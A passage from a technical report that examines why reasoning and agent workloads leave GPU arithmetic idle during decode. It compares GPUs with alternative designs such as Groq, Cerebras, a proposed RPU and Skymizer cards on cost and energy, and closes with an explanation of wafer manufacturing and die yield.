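Going from one conversation to 32 increases total output 15-fold and roughly halves each user's speed. With 32 conversations, the caches already hold more data than the weights, so sharing the weights begins to help less. Going from 32 to 193 adds only about 60% to total output, while each user's speed falls by almost three-quarters. The memory is full at 193 conversations, but reaching the balance point would take 456. Even at 193, arithmetic on the weights takes less than 1 of the 15 milliseconds.

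With long conversations, only five fit. Together they produce fewer tokens per second than a single user with a short document.

In *Mind the Memory Gap*, Recasens, Agullo and colleagues (2025) ran OPT-2.7B, a small model from 2022, on an H100 with short requests of about 500 tokens each. Processing 256 requests at once instead of one raised total output 34-fold, from 225 to 7,607 tokens per second, but reduced each user's speed from 225 to about 30. They found that output levels off in large batches because attention saturates the memory, with more than half of attention's cycles stalled while waiting for data. Many engineers had assumed that it levels off because the arithmetic units are finally busy.

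This conflicts with what Siavashi and colleagues found about attention, but Recasens and colleagues tested older models. In those models, every query head has its own keys and values, so attention reads much more data per operation. Newer attention software may also explain some of the difference. In July 2026, *SLIM* still described the causes of the plateau as poorly understood.

Running more than one copy of a model on the same GPU can recover some of the idle time, because one copy can compute while another waits for memory. When Recasens and colleagues did this, total output rose by 34% for a model with 1.3 billion weights, but by only 7% for one with 2.7 billion.

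A GPU often runs out of memory before the batch is large enough to keep its arithmetic units busy. Siavashi and colleagues tested Qwen3-32B, whose weights take up 62 GB, on an H100 with 94 GB of memory. With 2,048 tokens per conversation, the GPU could run 32 conversations at once, and its arithmetic units were 73% busy, although half of each matrix instruction was still padding. With 16,384 tokens per conversation, only four conversations fit in memory, and the arithmetic units were 24% busy.

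Mixture-of-experts models need even larger batches because users share an expert's weights only when their tokens go to the same expert. Qwen3-30B-A3B sends each token to 8 of its 128 experts in every layer. If the tokens spread evenly, each expert receives one-sixteenth of the batch, so reaching Rubin's 4-bit balance point would take about 7,300 conversations instead of 456. Only services with heavy traffic can realistically fill batches of that size, and they have to spread the model and its caches over many GPUs.

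Software can make room for more conversations. Older systems reserved a continuous stretch of memory for the longest possible answer, which wasted 60–80% of the memory reserved for caches. Singh reports that dividing the cache into small blocks and assigning them as needed cuts the waste to less than 4%. If many conversations start with the same instructions, the GPU can store that part of the cache once. Storing the cache in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16 saves space and reading time, but below 4 bits the quality of answers falls faster and faster unless the method is designed carefully.

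An operator that promises fast replies may have to keep batches small even if there is memory to spare. Adiletta and colleagues argue that this applies especially to reasoning models, whose users wait while the model writes thousands of tokens. Speculative decoding can raise intensity without adding users. A small model predicts the next several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass, so the predictions share one reading of the weights and of that user's cache. With eight predicted tokens for each of eight users, all 64 rows of the H100's matrix instruction would contain real tokens. The large model rejects some of the predictions, which wastes the arithmetic spent on them. This matters little in a small batch, where the circuits would otherwise be idle, but Adiletta and colleagues note that the technique stops being effective in large batches.

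## What different kinds of reasoning ask of the hardware

A language model can reason by writing out a long argument, by trying many answers and keeping the best, by calling other programs, or by passing part of a problem to a logic engine. Each can leave a GPU's arithmetic units idle, though for different reasons, and in some cases a better GPU would not help.

### Long chains of thought

During decode, a model that reasons at length does the same work per token as any other model, but it writes more tokens. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does the Energy Go?*, measured this with Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B on a server with two NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell GPUs. On 90 problems from AIME, an American mathematics contest, turning on the model's thinking mode raised its average output by about three-quarters, from 5,991 to 10,506 tokens. Energy per problem rose by about the same proportion,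 from 178 to 313 kilojoules, while energy per token changed by less than 1%.

Each GPU could draw 600 watts but used only about 420 when working on one problem at a time. Capping the GPUs at 400 watts did not slow them down, which suggests that memory limited their speed. But at 300 watts, their clock speed dropped so far that output fell to a third, so only some of their arithmetic capacity was spare.

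Reasoning also fills the KV cache. For the contract question, LLaMA-3 70B needs 1.3 GB of cache after reading the 4,000-token input, and 4.8 GB after 10,000 tokens of reasoning and a 500-token answer. A Rubin GPU with 4-bit weights has room for 193 conversations at 1.3 GB each, but only 53 at 4.8 GB. Long reasoning therefore makes batching, the main remedy for idle arithmetic units, less effective.

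More thinking does not always mean more work overall. *Agentic AI Workload Characterization* (Yuan, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Gemma4-31B on a set of data-analysis tasks. The model averaged 18 rounds of tool use with thinking turned on and 109 with it off. Without thinking, it often got stuck repeating file edits, 95% of which failed.

### Mixture-of-experts models

Many reasoning models use the mixture-of-experts design, which needs a lot of memory for weights that are mostly idle. Li and colleagues report that up to 95% of DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion weights are inactive for any one token. Even at 4 bits each, the weights take up 336 GB, so an operator needs at least two Rubin GPUs to serve a single user.

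Spreading the experts over several GPUs adds communication. In every layer that has experts, a GPU sends the token's list of numbers to the GPUs that hold the chosen experts, then waits for the results before starting the next layer. DeepSeek-V3 has 58 such layers, so each token needs 116 exchanges, one after another. At one byte per number, the list takes about 7 kilobytes, which a 3 TB/s link could carry in a few nanoseconds, but starting and routing a message takes much longer. If that delay were 5 microseconds, the exchanges would add 0.6 milliseconds per token regardless of bandwidth, compared with about 0.9 milliseconds to read the active weights from one Rubin GPU's memory. Ma and Patterson conclude that latency matters more than bandwidth in networks for decode, whereas engineers designed existing networks mainly for training, which sends much larger messages.

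Li and colleagues note that this design is also making memory the bottleneck in prefill, which usually keeps the arithmetic units busy. DeepSeek-V3 sends each token to 8 of 256 experts per layer, so each expert receives about 125 of the contract's 4,000 tokens. With 4-bit weights, that gives 500 operations per byte, well below Rubin's balance point of 1,820. Reaching that point would take an input of about 14,600 tokens, although operators can also combine several users' inputs.

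### Parallel sampling and tree search

In parallel sampling, the model writes many independent answers to one question, and software picks the best or most common. This suits a GPU much better than a single long chain of thought, because the GPU can process one user's answers as a batch. Suppose LLaMA-3 70B writes 64 answers of 500 tokens each to the contract question. Each time the GPU reads the weights, it uses them for all 64 answers, which also share one copy of the input's cache. The caches take up 12 GB in total, compared with 94 GB if every answer had its own copy.

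Tree search is harder to schedule. The model writes several possible next steps, a second model called a verifier scores them, and the search continues from the best. On any one question, each model has to wait for the other to finish. *Scepsy* (2026) traced 91 requests that used beam search, which keeps a fixed number of candidates at each stage. Both the number of calls to the writing model and the total time varied about 30-fold between requests. The writing model's share of the time was steadier, with a median of 64%. That steadiness helps an operator decide how many GPUs to give each model.

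Poor scheduling of several models can waste a lot of GPU time. *Latency-Aware Orchestration for Multi-Agent LLM Workflows on Heterogeneous GPUs* (2026) tested workflows in which models pass work to one another. Under two existing scheduling methods, GPUs working on school mathematics problems spent roughly 70% of their time holding a model that was not generating anything, compared with 14% for meeting summaries. A new scheduler cut this idle time on the mathematics problems from about 60 to 18 GPU-seconds per task, on the same GPUs. Much of the waste therefore came from software rather than chip design.

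### Agents that call tools

An agent is a model that works in a loop. It calls a tool, such as a web search or a command that runs a program, then uses the result to choose its next step. The GPU runs the model, but most tools run on CPUs. Studies report widely different splits of time between the two.

*Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution* (Raj, Kundu and colleagues, 2025) tested five agents on two servers. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (Chang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) covered ten applications, most with much larger models. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collected records of 43 developers' real work with the coding agents Claude Code and Codex.

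| Study | What it measured | Share of time outside the language model |
|---|---|---|
| Raj and colleagues | five agents, models of up to 32 billion weights | about 12% to 89% |
| Yuan and colleagues | Claude Code with two models of 27 and 31 billion weights, on two H100s | 2% to 29% |
| Chang and colleagues | ten applications | largest or joint-largest part in five of the ten, up to 90% |
| Zhu and colleagues | about 4,300 coding sessions | 60% of all response time, but far less in a typical request |

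The choice of tool explains much of the range. Raj and colleagues' highest figure comes from an agent that compares each question with every entry in a 115 GB collection of documents. Approximate search methods skip most of those comparisons, so that agent is an extreme case. The share also depends on the GPU. In a coding agent, tools took 25–38% of the time on the server with the slower GPU and up to 65% on the server with the faster one, mainly because the model finished sooner. Two of the authors work at Intel, which sells CPUs, but one of them also co-wrote the study by Yuan and colleagues, which found the lowest shares.

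Averages can also obscure the effect of a few long tool calls. In Zhu and colleagues' data, the median request involved 29 seconds of generation and 0.3 seconds of tool use, but tool calls longer than a minute made up 85% of all tool time despite being only 4% of calls.

An agent can also spend time outside the model without keeping a CPU busy, for example while waiting for a website or for the user's permission to run a command. In the application where Chang and colleagues measured 90%, the agent was running machine-learning experiments, some of them on GPUs. Coding agents often run their commands on the developer's own computer, which puts no load on the data centre's CPUs.

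A GPU that serves only one agent sits idle during tool calls. When Luo and colleagues ran a coding agent by itself, its two GPUs drew about 800 watts while generating and 150 watts while tools ran. The agent used 63 times as much energy per token as a busy server handling many chats. Solving the AIME problems, which involved no tools, used 32 times as much. Most of the gap therefore comes from the lack of batching, while tools and longer inputs about doubled it. In a shared service, other users' requests can fill the pauses.

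Memory is a more persistent problem. Zhu and colleagues found that at a typical step the model reuses 119,000 tokens of stored context, takes in 875 new ones and writes only 214. In LLaMA-3 70B, caching that much context would take 39 GB, more than the model's weights at 4 bits, and the GPU would have to reread the cache for each of the 214 tokens. Chang and colleagues measured caches of up to 11 GB per session and found that sessions often wait for minutes or hours between steps. The tools also need ordinary DRAM, typically 0.8 GB per session but up to 28 GB while compiling and testing software.

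Yuan and colleagues tested what happens when the caches no longer fit in memory. With 15 agents sharing two H100s, 99% of the earlier context was still in memory when the GPUs needed it, and each agent wrote 30 tokens per second. With 25 agents, only 19% was still there, so the GPUs had to recompute the rest, and each agent's speed fell to 10 tokens per second. At those speeds, 25 agents writing at once would produce less text in total than 15.

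CPUs nevertheless ran short in 2026. Early in the year, some customers in China were waiting up to six months for Intel server CPUs and 8 to 10 weeks for AMD's, according to a Reuters report relayed in Macao News' *Chinese buyers struggle with long waits for CPUs as demand outstrips supply*. In April, Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, told investors that data centres had gone from one CPU for every eight GPUs to one for every four, and were heading towards equal numbers, according to Tech Times' *CPU Walkout Confirmed* (2026). On 29 October, Tan said that Intel had still been unable to meet demand in the third quarter, as Martin (2026) reported in *Intel's CEO Is 'Disappointed' It Couldn't Meet 'Strong' CPU Demand*.

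Agents are only part of the explanation. Reuters also blamed Intel's manufacturing problems, scarce memory chips and TSMC's decision to give AI chips priority. Intel and AMD benefit from the idea that AI needs more CPUs, and their lost sales do not show that finished GPUs are sitting idle for lack of CPUs. Making more CPUs could even reduce the supply of GPUs. TSMC makes the chip designer Arm's new server CPU on a 3-nanometre process, the same generation that Rubin uses, and Arm's chief executive says wafers are the only limit on sales.

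### Symbolic and probabilistic reasoning

Neuro-symbolic systems combine a neural network with explicit logic or probability calculations. In Google's AlphaGeometry, for example, a language model suggests points or lines to add to a diagram, and a deduction engine works out what follows from them.

A typical logic solver guesses whether one statement is true, follows the consequences through its rules, and backs up if it reaches a contradiction. Each read depends on what the solver has just found, so its reads are scattered around memory. GPUs handle this kind of work badly. They run threads in groups of 32 that carry out the same instruction together, so when threads in a group need to take different branches, some have to wait.

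Wan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *REASON*, profiled six neuro-symbolic systems on a machine with an NVIDIA A6000 workstation GPU and Intel CPUs. The symbolic and probabilistic parts took 35–64% of the run time. In AlphaGeometry they took 64% of the time but did only 19% of the arithmetic. The group also compared individual operations:

| | Matrix multiplication | Logic |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic throughput, share of peak | 96.8% | 14.7% |
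| Threads active in each group | 96.3% | 54.0% |
| Reads served by the nearest on-chip memory | 88.5% | 37.0% |
| Memory bandwidth used | 39.8% | 70.3% |

Probability calculations fell between neural networks and logic, at 31–35% of peak arithmetic. But neural networks can be less efficient than this comparison suggests. In Siavashi and colleagues' small-batch decode tests on an H100, matrix multiplication reached only 7.9% of peak. The chips and tests differ, but ordinary text generation can evidently leave as much arithmetic capacity unused as logic does.

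The symbolic part's share of the running time depends on the size of the neural network beside it. When Wan and colleagues put a smaller language model into two of their systems, the symbolic share rose from 35–37% to 66–69%. A larger model would presumably lower it. In *Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2021), Susskind, Arden and colleagues studied three older systems and found that the neural part took most of the time wherever they could separate the two. Wan and colleagues were proposing a chip to speed up the symbolic parts, which gave them a reason to choose systems where those parts took a lot of time.

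No public figure seems to exist for how much deployed AI works this way, but the share is probably very small. The six systems are research projects. None of the ten applications that Chang and colleagues chose as representative has a logic solver or probability engine among its main components. In Zhu and colleagues' records, more than 80% of tool calls ran a command or read or edited a file. An agent that needs a solver can run it on a CPU. GPUs are therefore a poor match for symbolic reasoning, but this has little effect on how well they serve most users.

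### Work that keeps the arithmetic units busy

Several important workloads fit GPUs well. A large training run processes millions of tokens at each step, so each weight the chip reads is used for many tokens. Prefill is similar on a smaller scale. Li and colleagues calculate that one of Alibaba's Qwen3 models needs about 100 times as many bytes per operation in decode as in prefill.

Agents spend little time on prefill as long as their caches stay in memory, with Yuan and colleagues putting it at 1.4–9% of the model's running time. But real services often lose the cache while a user is reading or typing. Zhu and colleagues found that such losses made the models prefill 3.8 times as many tokens as the new text alone required.

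Diffusion models, which generate most AI images, start with noise and refine the whole picture over a series of passes. If a model divides an image into 4,096 patches, it applies each weight to all of them in every pass. With 4-bit weights, that comes to about 16,000 operations per byte, nine times Rubin's balance point. Of the recent trends that Ma and Patterson list, diffusion is the only one that mainly needs more arithmetic. Some developers also use it for text, and if that became common, the case against GPUs would be much weaker.

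Even reasoning models generate some of their text in conditions that suit a GPU. Developers train them with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts each problem many times and software rewards the attempts that succeed. No user is waiting, so batches can be as large as memory allows. Raj and colleagues measured the effect of batch size on a web-search agent's model, though they were not training it. On an H200 GPU, raising the batch from 1 to 512 requests increased throughput 21-fold, from 1,566 to 32,860 tokens per second, but the last doubling added only 13%. In reinforcement learning, the batch also shrinks as short attempts finish, unless the software keeps adding new problems.

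The table lists the resource that usually limits each workload and the others that can take its place.

| Workload | Usual limit | Other possible limits |
|---|---|---|
| Long chain of thought | memory bandwidth | memory capacity, with many users |
| Mixture-of-experts decode | memory capacity and bandwidth | network latency |
| Parallel sampling | memory bandwidth | arithmetic, in very large batches |
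| Tree search | memory bandwidth | memory capacity; waiting between models |
| Tool-using agent | memory capacity and bandwidth | CPU, when tools do heavy computing |
| Symbolic or probabilistic reasoning | memory bandwidth, because of scattered reads | CPU, if the solver runs there |
| Sampling for reinforcement learning | memory capacity, which limits the batch | arithmetic, with short answers |
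| Long-prompt prefill | arithmetic | memory bandwidth, in mixture-of-experts models |
| Training | arithmetic | network bandwidth |
| Diffusion | arithmetic | memory bandwidth, for small outputs |

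## Whether other processors would serve reasoning better

The argument that reasoning models need a different processor has four premises:

1. Reasoning models spend most of their time in decode.
2. Memory limits the speed of decode.
3. GPUs spend much of their cost and power on arithmetic that decode cannot use.
4. Another design would produce more tokens per dollar or per watt.

Decode takes most of the time in a long chain of thought. Some agents spend longer on tools than on decoding, however, and a faster decoder would not shorten the time spent on tools. Memory limits decode in most tests, but launch and synchronization delays often keep an H100 far below its peak bandwidth. A rival chip would have to remove those delays as well as read memory faster.

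Leaving out some of a GPU's arithmetic circuits would save little money, because Epoch AI estimates that logic dies made up only about 13% of spending on AI chip components in late 2025. NVIDIA reported a gross margin of 74.8% for the quarter that ended in October 2026, so production costs were only about a quarter of its revenue. A competitor could undercut its GPUs by accepting a lower margin, whatever the design of the competing chip.

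Power gives the argument more support. Adiletta and colleagues estimate that memory gets only 30–40% of the power budget in chips such as the H100. Idle circuits draw less power than busy ones, so a GPU does not waste all of the remaining 60–70% during decode. But the operator still has to pay for a power supply and cooling that can handle the chip's full rated power.

The premise that another design would do better is the weakest, because it depends on how many users share the hardware and how fast each needs an answer. In *Rethinking Heterogeneous System Disaggregation for Subquadratic Attention*, Tschand, Oswald and colleagues (2026) modelled Rubin GPUs with and without specialized decode chips from Groq, under the same power budget. With the Groq chips, the top speed for each user was 2.7 to 3.4 times that of plain GPUs, or 1.8 to 2.2 times that of GPUs with speculative decoding. But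 when users could accept slower answers, GPUs alone produced 1.1 to 2.1 times as many total tokens as the combined system. Most of the group work at NVIDIA, which sells both kinds of chip.

### Keeping the model in on-chip memory

Some processors avoid HBM by holding the model in on-chip SRAM. Groq designed its chips to work together in large numbers, and NVIDIA now sells the latest version, Groq 3. Cerebras makes a single processor out of an entire wafer.

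A Groq 3 chip reads its SRAM at 150 TB/s, compared with 19.2 TB/s for a Rubin GPU's HBM under NVIDIA's revised specification. Tschand and colleagues put the Groq chip's balance point for 8-bit arithmetic at 8.2 operations per byte, compared with 758 for Rubin. Attention during decode performs close to 8.2 operations per byte, so it can use a far larger share of the Groq chip's arithmetic circuits than of Rubin's.

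The design also removes many of the delays that slow GPUs. NVIDIA explains that the compiler schedules every calculation and data transfer to the clock cycle before the program starts. Chips can therefore send data as soon as it is ready, without first checking that the receiver is free.

The drawback is capacity, since each Groq 3 chip stores only 500 MB. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 takes up about 400 GB at 4 bits per weight, which would fill 800 of these chips, or more than three racks, but would fit in the memory of two Rubin GPUs. Yuan and Long calculate in *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (2026) that the model would need about 1,700 of Groq's original chips or nine Cerebras wafers. Roughly 60 dies of the maximum size fit on a wafer, so nine wafers could provide enough for about 270 Rubin GPUs at two dies each, ignoring defects and differences in manufacturing process. Ma and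 Patterson write that Groq and Cerebras both chose SRAM before language models grew so large, and later had to add external memory.

Adiletta and colleagues collected published speeds for systems running a Llama model with 70 billion weights for one user, all with speculative decoding. Dividing each system's rated power by its speed gives a rough estimate of the energy it uses per token.

| System | Hardware | Rated power | Tokens per second | Joules per token |
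|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H200 | 1 GPU | 0.7 kW | 134 | 5 |
| Groq, original chip | about 500 chips | 100 kW | 1,678 | 60 |
| Cerebras WSE-3 | 4 wafers | 136 kW | 2,148 | 63 |

The calculation assigns all the power to one user, although each system can serve several at once, so the real figures are lower. Still, these systems achieved their speed by using much more hardware and power. At the speeds in the table, 10,000 tokens of reasoning take 75 seconds on the H200 and 5 seconds on Cerebras. Some customers will pay a lot for that difference, but the speed difference does not show that SRAM produces cheaper tokens.

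### Designs that researchers have only simulated or proposed

Operators can speed up decode by spreading a model over more GPUs, but each GPU comes with a fixed amount of memory, much of which then stays empty. Adiletta and colleagues propose a Reasoning Processing Unit (RPU) that would pair small compute chips with small memory stacks. Each stack would hold only 768 MB and supply 256 GB/s of bandwidth. This memory would cost 1.8 times as much per gigabyte as HBM3e, the version of HBM in the H200, but provide five times the bandwidth per dollar.

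Small chips also make it easier to connect the memory. HBM connects along the edge of a chip, and several small chips have more edge than one large chip of the same total area. With the same area of compute silicon as an H100, the RPU would have about 600 mm of edge for memory connections, versus the H100's 60 mm. It would perform only 32 operations per byte of bandwidth, compared with 208 for Rubin's 16-bit arithmetic.

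In simulation with a single user, the RPU generated tokens from a Llama model with 405 billion weights 45 times as fast as four H100s with the same total power rating as the RPU. With smaller Llama models, its speed advantage fell from 40–50 times in small batches to 15–20 times in larger ones. The four H100s used 6.5 times as much energy per answer as one version of the design.

Those ratios compare a simulated chip with a real GPU from 2022, whose results include software delays. The group also assumed a 2-nanometre process, which is more advanced than Rubin's, and a type of memory that has only been proposed. Rubin already has about 1.7 times the H100's bandwidth per watt. On paper, the RPU would have about seven times as much bandwidth per watt as Rubin, so it might keep a large advantage, but much less than 45-fold.

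Ma and Patterson suggest four directions for research. Their figures are approximate specifications, not test results.

| Proposal | Expected gain | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth flash | about 10 times the capacity of HBM at a similar read speed | wears out with writing; each read is slow to start |
| Processing near memory | 2–5 times the bandwidth per watt | software has to divide the model between memory units |
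| 3D stacking | HBM's bandwidth for a third to half of the power, or more bandwidth with a custom design | harder to cool |
| Low-latency networks | faster exchanges between chips | may carry less data per second |

High-bandwidth flash would stack flash chips the way HBM stacks DRAM. A single 512 GB stack could hold all of DeepSeek-V3's weights at 4 bits each, but it would read them no faster than an HBM stack and could draw twice as much power. It would suit weights and reference documents, while the KV cache would stay in DRAM.

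Processing near memory shortens the distance data travels. Some designs put small processors on the memory die, which would raise bandwidth per watt 5–10 times, but software would then have to cut the model into pieces of 32–64 MB that rarely exchange data. Ma and Patterson prefer to put the processor and memory on separate dies, where each piece can be hundreds of times larger. Manufacturers can then also make the processor on a logic process, which produces faster logic that uses less power than a memory process does.

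3D stacking puts the processor and memory on top of each other and connects them with vertical wires. A stack has less surface for removing heat than chips that lie side by side. Ma and Patterson suggest running the processor slowly to keep it cool, which decode can tolerate.

Their network proposals address the delays caused by small, frequent messages in mixture-of-experts models. Faster memory alone would not remove these delays. Under the proposals, data would pass through fewer switches, some of which would combine results on the way. A chip could also store small incoming messages in SRAM instead of slower external memory.

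### A cheaper chip with less arithmetic

Yuan and Long make the case for slower memory, and more of it, with much less arithmetic. Their example is the HTX-301, a card from the Taiwanese company Skymizer with 28-nanometre chips and ordinary DDR5 memory. They compare the cost of running DeepSeek-R1 on these cards and on H100s, using the formula

cost per million tokens = (price ÷ 17,520 + kilowatts × $0.20) ÷ millions of tokens per hour

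The 17,520 is the number of hours in two years, over which they spread the purchase price, and $0.20 is the price of a kilowatt-hour. They assume that the hardware runs without a break. A server with eight H100s costs $350,000 and draws 5 kilowatts. If it serves 16 users at 17 tokens per second each, it produces 0.98 million tokens an hour, so

($350,000 ÷ 17,520 + 5 × $0.20) ÷ 0.98 ≈ $21 per million tokens

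| System | Price | Users and speed | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four HTX-301 cards | $28,000 | 2 at 20 tokens per second | $12 |
| Eight H100s | $350,000 | 16 at 17 tokens per second | $21 |
| Eight H100s, larger batch | $350,000 | 100 at 6 tokens per second | $9.41 |
| 96 H100s | $4.2 million | thousands | $0.26 |

The cards beat the eight-GPU server only when the server has few users. Yuan and Long dismiss the larger batch because 6 tokens per second is slower than people read, but a background agent may not need to match reading speed. The 96-GPU cluster is about 46 times cheaper per token than the cards because it has enough users to keep its arithmetic units much busier.

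Even the advantage over the small server depends on the price of the cards. Yuan and Long estimate that the parts for one card cost $6,600 and the finished card costs $7,000. Four cards at that price come to exactly $28,000, which leaves nothing for the server around them and almost nothing for Skymizer's profit. The price of the H100s includes NVIDIA's margin. If Skymizer's system sold for about $52,000, it would cost as much per token as the server with 16 users. Electricity hardly affects the result, since it is $1 of the server's $21 an hour.

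The cards' speed is a rating, not an independent measurement. It is plausible because reaching it would take only about 36% of their combined memory bandwidth. Skymizer's chief executive and a product director helped Yuan and Long with the cards' specifications and parts prices.

The comparison also leaves out prefill, where the cards' slow arithmetic matters. At peak speed, and counting only the arithmetic on the weights, four cards would need about 5 seconds to read a 4,000-token contract, while the H100 server would need 0.04 seconds. The cards would need two and a half minutes to read the 119,000 tokens of context typical of a coding agent. Yuan and Long suggest that a GPU could handle prefill, but adding one would raise the cost.

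They present the cards as a product for offices and small private installations, not as a replacement for GPUs in data centres. A business with two users who need to keep their data on site might reasonably buy them. The cards would not suit anyone who needs answers quickly, since 10,500 tokens of reasoning and answer would take almost nine minutes.

### The case for keeping GPUs

Supporters of GPUs point out that models change faster than chips. Patel and Singh find that specialized chips do best on stable, high-volume work. Groq's original chip shows the risk of specializing, because its designers had image-recognition networks in mind. NVIDIA announced Rubin CPX, a prefill chip with cheaper memory than HBM, in September 2025, but had apparently dropped it by March 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *How Nvidia's $20 billion Groq 3 LPU deal reshapes the Nvidia Vera* (2026).

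GPUs also have mature software, and an operator can switch them between training and inference as demand changes. In November 2026, NVIDIA's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that customers renewing rentals of Hopper GPUs, the generation that includes the H100, had agreed to pay up to twice the original rate (Observer, *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips*, 2026). The increase shows that older GPUs are still useful, but customers may also be paying more because new ones are scarce.

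The same article quotes an investor who expects NVIDIA to lose some of the inference market, and describes strong sales of Google's TPU. A shift to TPUs would not necessarily support the mismatch argument, because the latest TPU has much the same imbalance as the H100. Yuan and Long calculate that its balance point is 626 operations per byte for 8-bit arithmetic, slightly higher than the H100's 591.

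Operators can also keep GPUs for prefill and training and add other chips for decode. NVIDIA adopted this approach after agreeing a $20 billion licensing and hiring deal with Groq on 24 December 2025. It unveiled Groq 3 in March 2026, and on 24 August NVIDIA (2026) announced full production of the LPX, a rack of 256 Groq 3 chips. NVIDIA describes three ways to combine it with a rack of Rubin GPUs:

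- The GPUs handle prefill and pass the KV cache to the LPX, which does all of decode. The weights and cache have to fit in SRAM.
- The GPUs keep the cache and compute attention, while the LPX runs the feed-forward networks. Data crosses between the racks repeatedly for every token.
- For speculative decoding, the LPX runs the small model and the GPUs run the large one.

Tschand and colleagues divide the work differently, because many newer models use full attention in only a few layers. In Google's Gemma 4 31B, 50 of the 60 layers attend to no more than the 1,024 most recent tokens. The group would keep the full-attention layers on GPUs and move the rest to Groq chips, so that data moves between the racks less often.

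They tested this on eight B200 GPUs, four of which stood in for Groq chips. To imitate a chip with less arithmetic capacity, they restricted each of those four to 16 of its 148 blocks of arithmetic circuits. The system produced 63–97% as many tokens as unrestricted GPUs on an estimated 57% of the power. Tokens per joule rose by an average of 31% to 56%, depending on the model. They measured token output directly, but the energy gain is partly an estimate because they left out the memory's power for the four restricted GPUs, as Groq chips have no HBM. Splitting prefill and decode between ordinary GPUs did not save energy in these tests, although they note that it often works better in production.

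The best public measurement of the LPX comes from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which recorded 3,431 tokens per second for Gemma 4 31B with 100,000 tokens of context. NVIDIA says this is four times as fast as the nearest competitor, but StorageReview notes that the LPX ran on a private test service, while the rival figures came from live public services. NVIDIA also projects that adding the LPX will give up to 35 times as much output per megawatt for models with a trillion weights. The baseline is the older Blackwell rack alone, so some of the projected gain comes from replacing Blackwell with Rubin.

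Evidence of large-scale use is still limited. The cloud company Nebius was the first to adopt the LPX and planned to have it running by the end of 2026, according to *Nvidia begins production of Groq AI racks after $20B purchase* (Avcıoğlu, 2026). In March, NVIDIA's then chief executive, Jensen Huang, predicted that Groq chips would take up a quarter of the data-centre capacity for coding. The highlights of NVIDIA's November results mention shipments of Vera Rubin racks but not the LPX. The Vera Rubin shipments brought in nearly $20 billion in one quarter, according to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). NVIDIA expects GPU racks to do most inference and offers the LPX for work that needs the fastest replies.

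### Which designs avoid scarce parts

With HBM and CoWoS in short supply, a slower chip could still be worth making if its parts were easier to get. Groq 3 needs no HBM, and Samsung makes it on a 4-nanometre process, so it does not compete with Rubin for TSMC's wafers. But it would take 576 Groq 3 chips to store as much as one Rubin GPU, which has two large dies. Using SRAM instead of HBM therefore avoids the memory shortage but requires much more logic silicon. An LPX that works alongside Rubin GPUs also depends on their HBM.

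The unbuilt designs offer less relief. The RPU would need specially made memory stacks, advanced packaging and the newest logic process. High-bandwidth flash could replace some HBM, and Ma and Patterson expect it to ease the memory shortage, but flash prices also jumped in 2026. Processing near memory and 3D stacking mostly rearrange the same memory and logic dies, and they often make packaging harder.

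Skymizer's cards avoid HBM, CoWoS and advanced logic. Yuan and Long conclude that the cards need no rationed parts, but ordinary memory was also scarce in 2026. They themselves report that Apple stopped selling its Mac Studio computer with more than 96 GB of memory because of the shortage. Large services would also need many cards. Matching the output of the 96-GPU cluster would take about 6,600 of the four-card systems, which would use 3.4 million GB of DDR5, compared with the cluster's 7,680 GB of HBM.

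## Making the chips: wafers, lithography and factory space

Switching from GPUs to other accelerators would not remove the need for advanced wafers, because most rival chips come from the same factories. In 2026 the newest chips from NVIDIA, Google, Amazon and AMD all depended on TSMC's N3 family of manufacturing processes, and TSMC could not make enough N3 wafers to meet demand. It can increase supply by getting more chips from each wafer, making more wafers with its existing machines, or building new factories, which takes years.

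### How a wafer is made

Machines build up the chips on a wafer one layer at a time, and a typical layer goes like this:

1. One machine covers the wafer with a thin film, and another adds a coat of light-sensitive resist.
2. A lithography machine projects the layer's pattern onto the resist, one rectangle at a time, until it has covered the wafer.
3. A chemical wash removes the resist from the parts of the film that have to go.
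4. An etching machine cuts away the film wherever the resist is missing.
5. Other machines strip off the remaining resist, clean and flatten the surface, and check it for errors.

The first layers form billions of transistors, and later ones form the copper wiring that connects them. An advanced chip needs dozens of layers and more than a thousand steps. The "3-nanometre" in a process name is a label for a generation of technology, and no part of the transistor is that small.

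The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, compared with 193 nanometres for the deep ultraviolet (DUV) light that most older machines use. An EUV machine makes this light by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin tens of thousands of times a second. Air and glass absorb it, so the machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes EUV machines. Coarser layers still use DUV, so a factory needs both kinds of machine.

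### Why large dies yield worse

A speck of dust or a flaw in the pattern can ruin a die. Larger dies are more likely to contain at least one defect, and fewer of them fit on a wafer.

Take a die of 800 mm², close to the largest that a lithography machine can print in one exposure. A 300 mm wafer has an area of about 70,700 mm², enough for 88 such dies if none were lost at the edge. But rectangles do not fill a circle, and a common approximation subtracts the incomplete ones:

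positions = πr² ÷ A − 2πr ÷ √(2A) = 88.4 − 23.6 ≈ 65

where r is the wafer's radius (150 mm) and A is the area of the die.

The simplest yield model assumes that defects fall at random, independently of one another, and that any defect ruins a die. The share of dies with no defects is then

yield = e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of defects per square centimetre. With 0.1 defects per cm² and a die of 8 cm², the average die has 0.8 defects, and e^(−0.8) is about 45%. The wafer therefore gives about 29 good dies, enough for 14 GPUs that use two dies each, as Rubin does. The table compares this with a phone chip of 100 mm² at different defect rates.

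| Defects per cm² | Good phone chips, of 640 | Good 800 mm² dies, of 65 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 609 (95%) | 44 (67%) |
| 0.1 | 579 (90%) | 29 (45%) |
| 0.3 | 474 (74%) | 6 (9%) |

Halving the defect rate from 0.1 to 0.05 would raise the output of large dies by half without new machines, but would raise the output of phone chips by only 5%. New processes usually start with more defects, which phone makers can tolerate much better than designers of large accelerators can.

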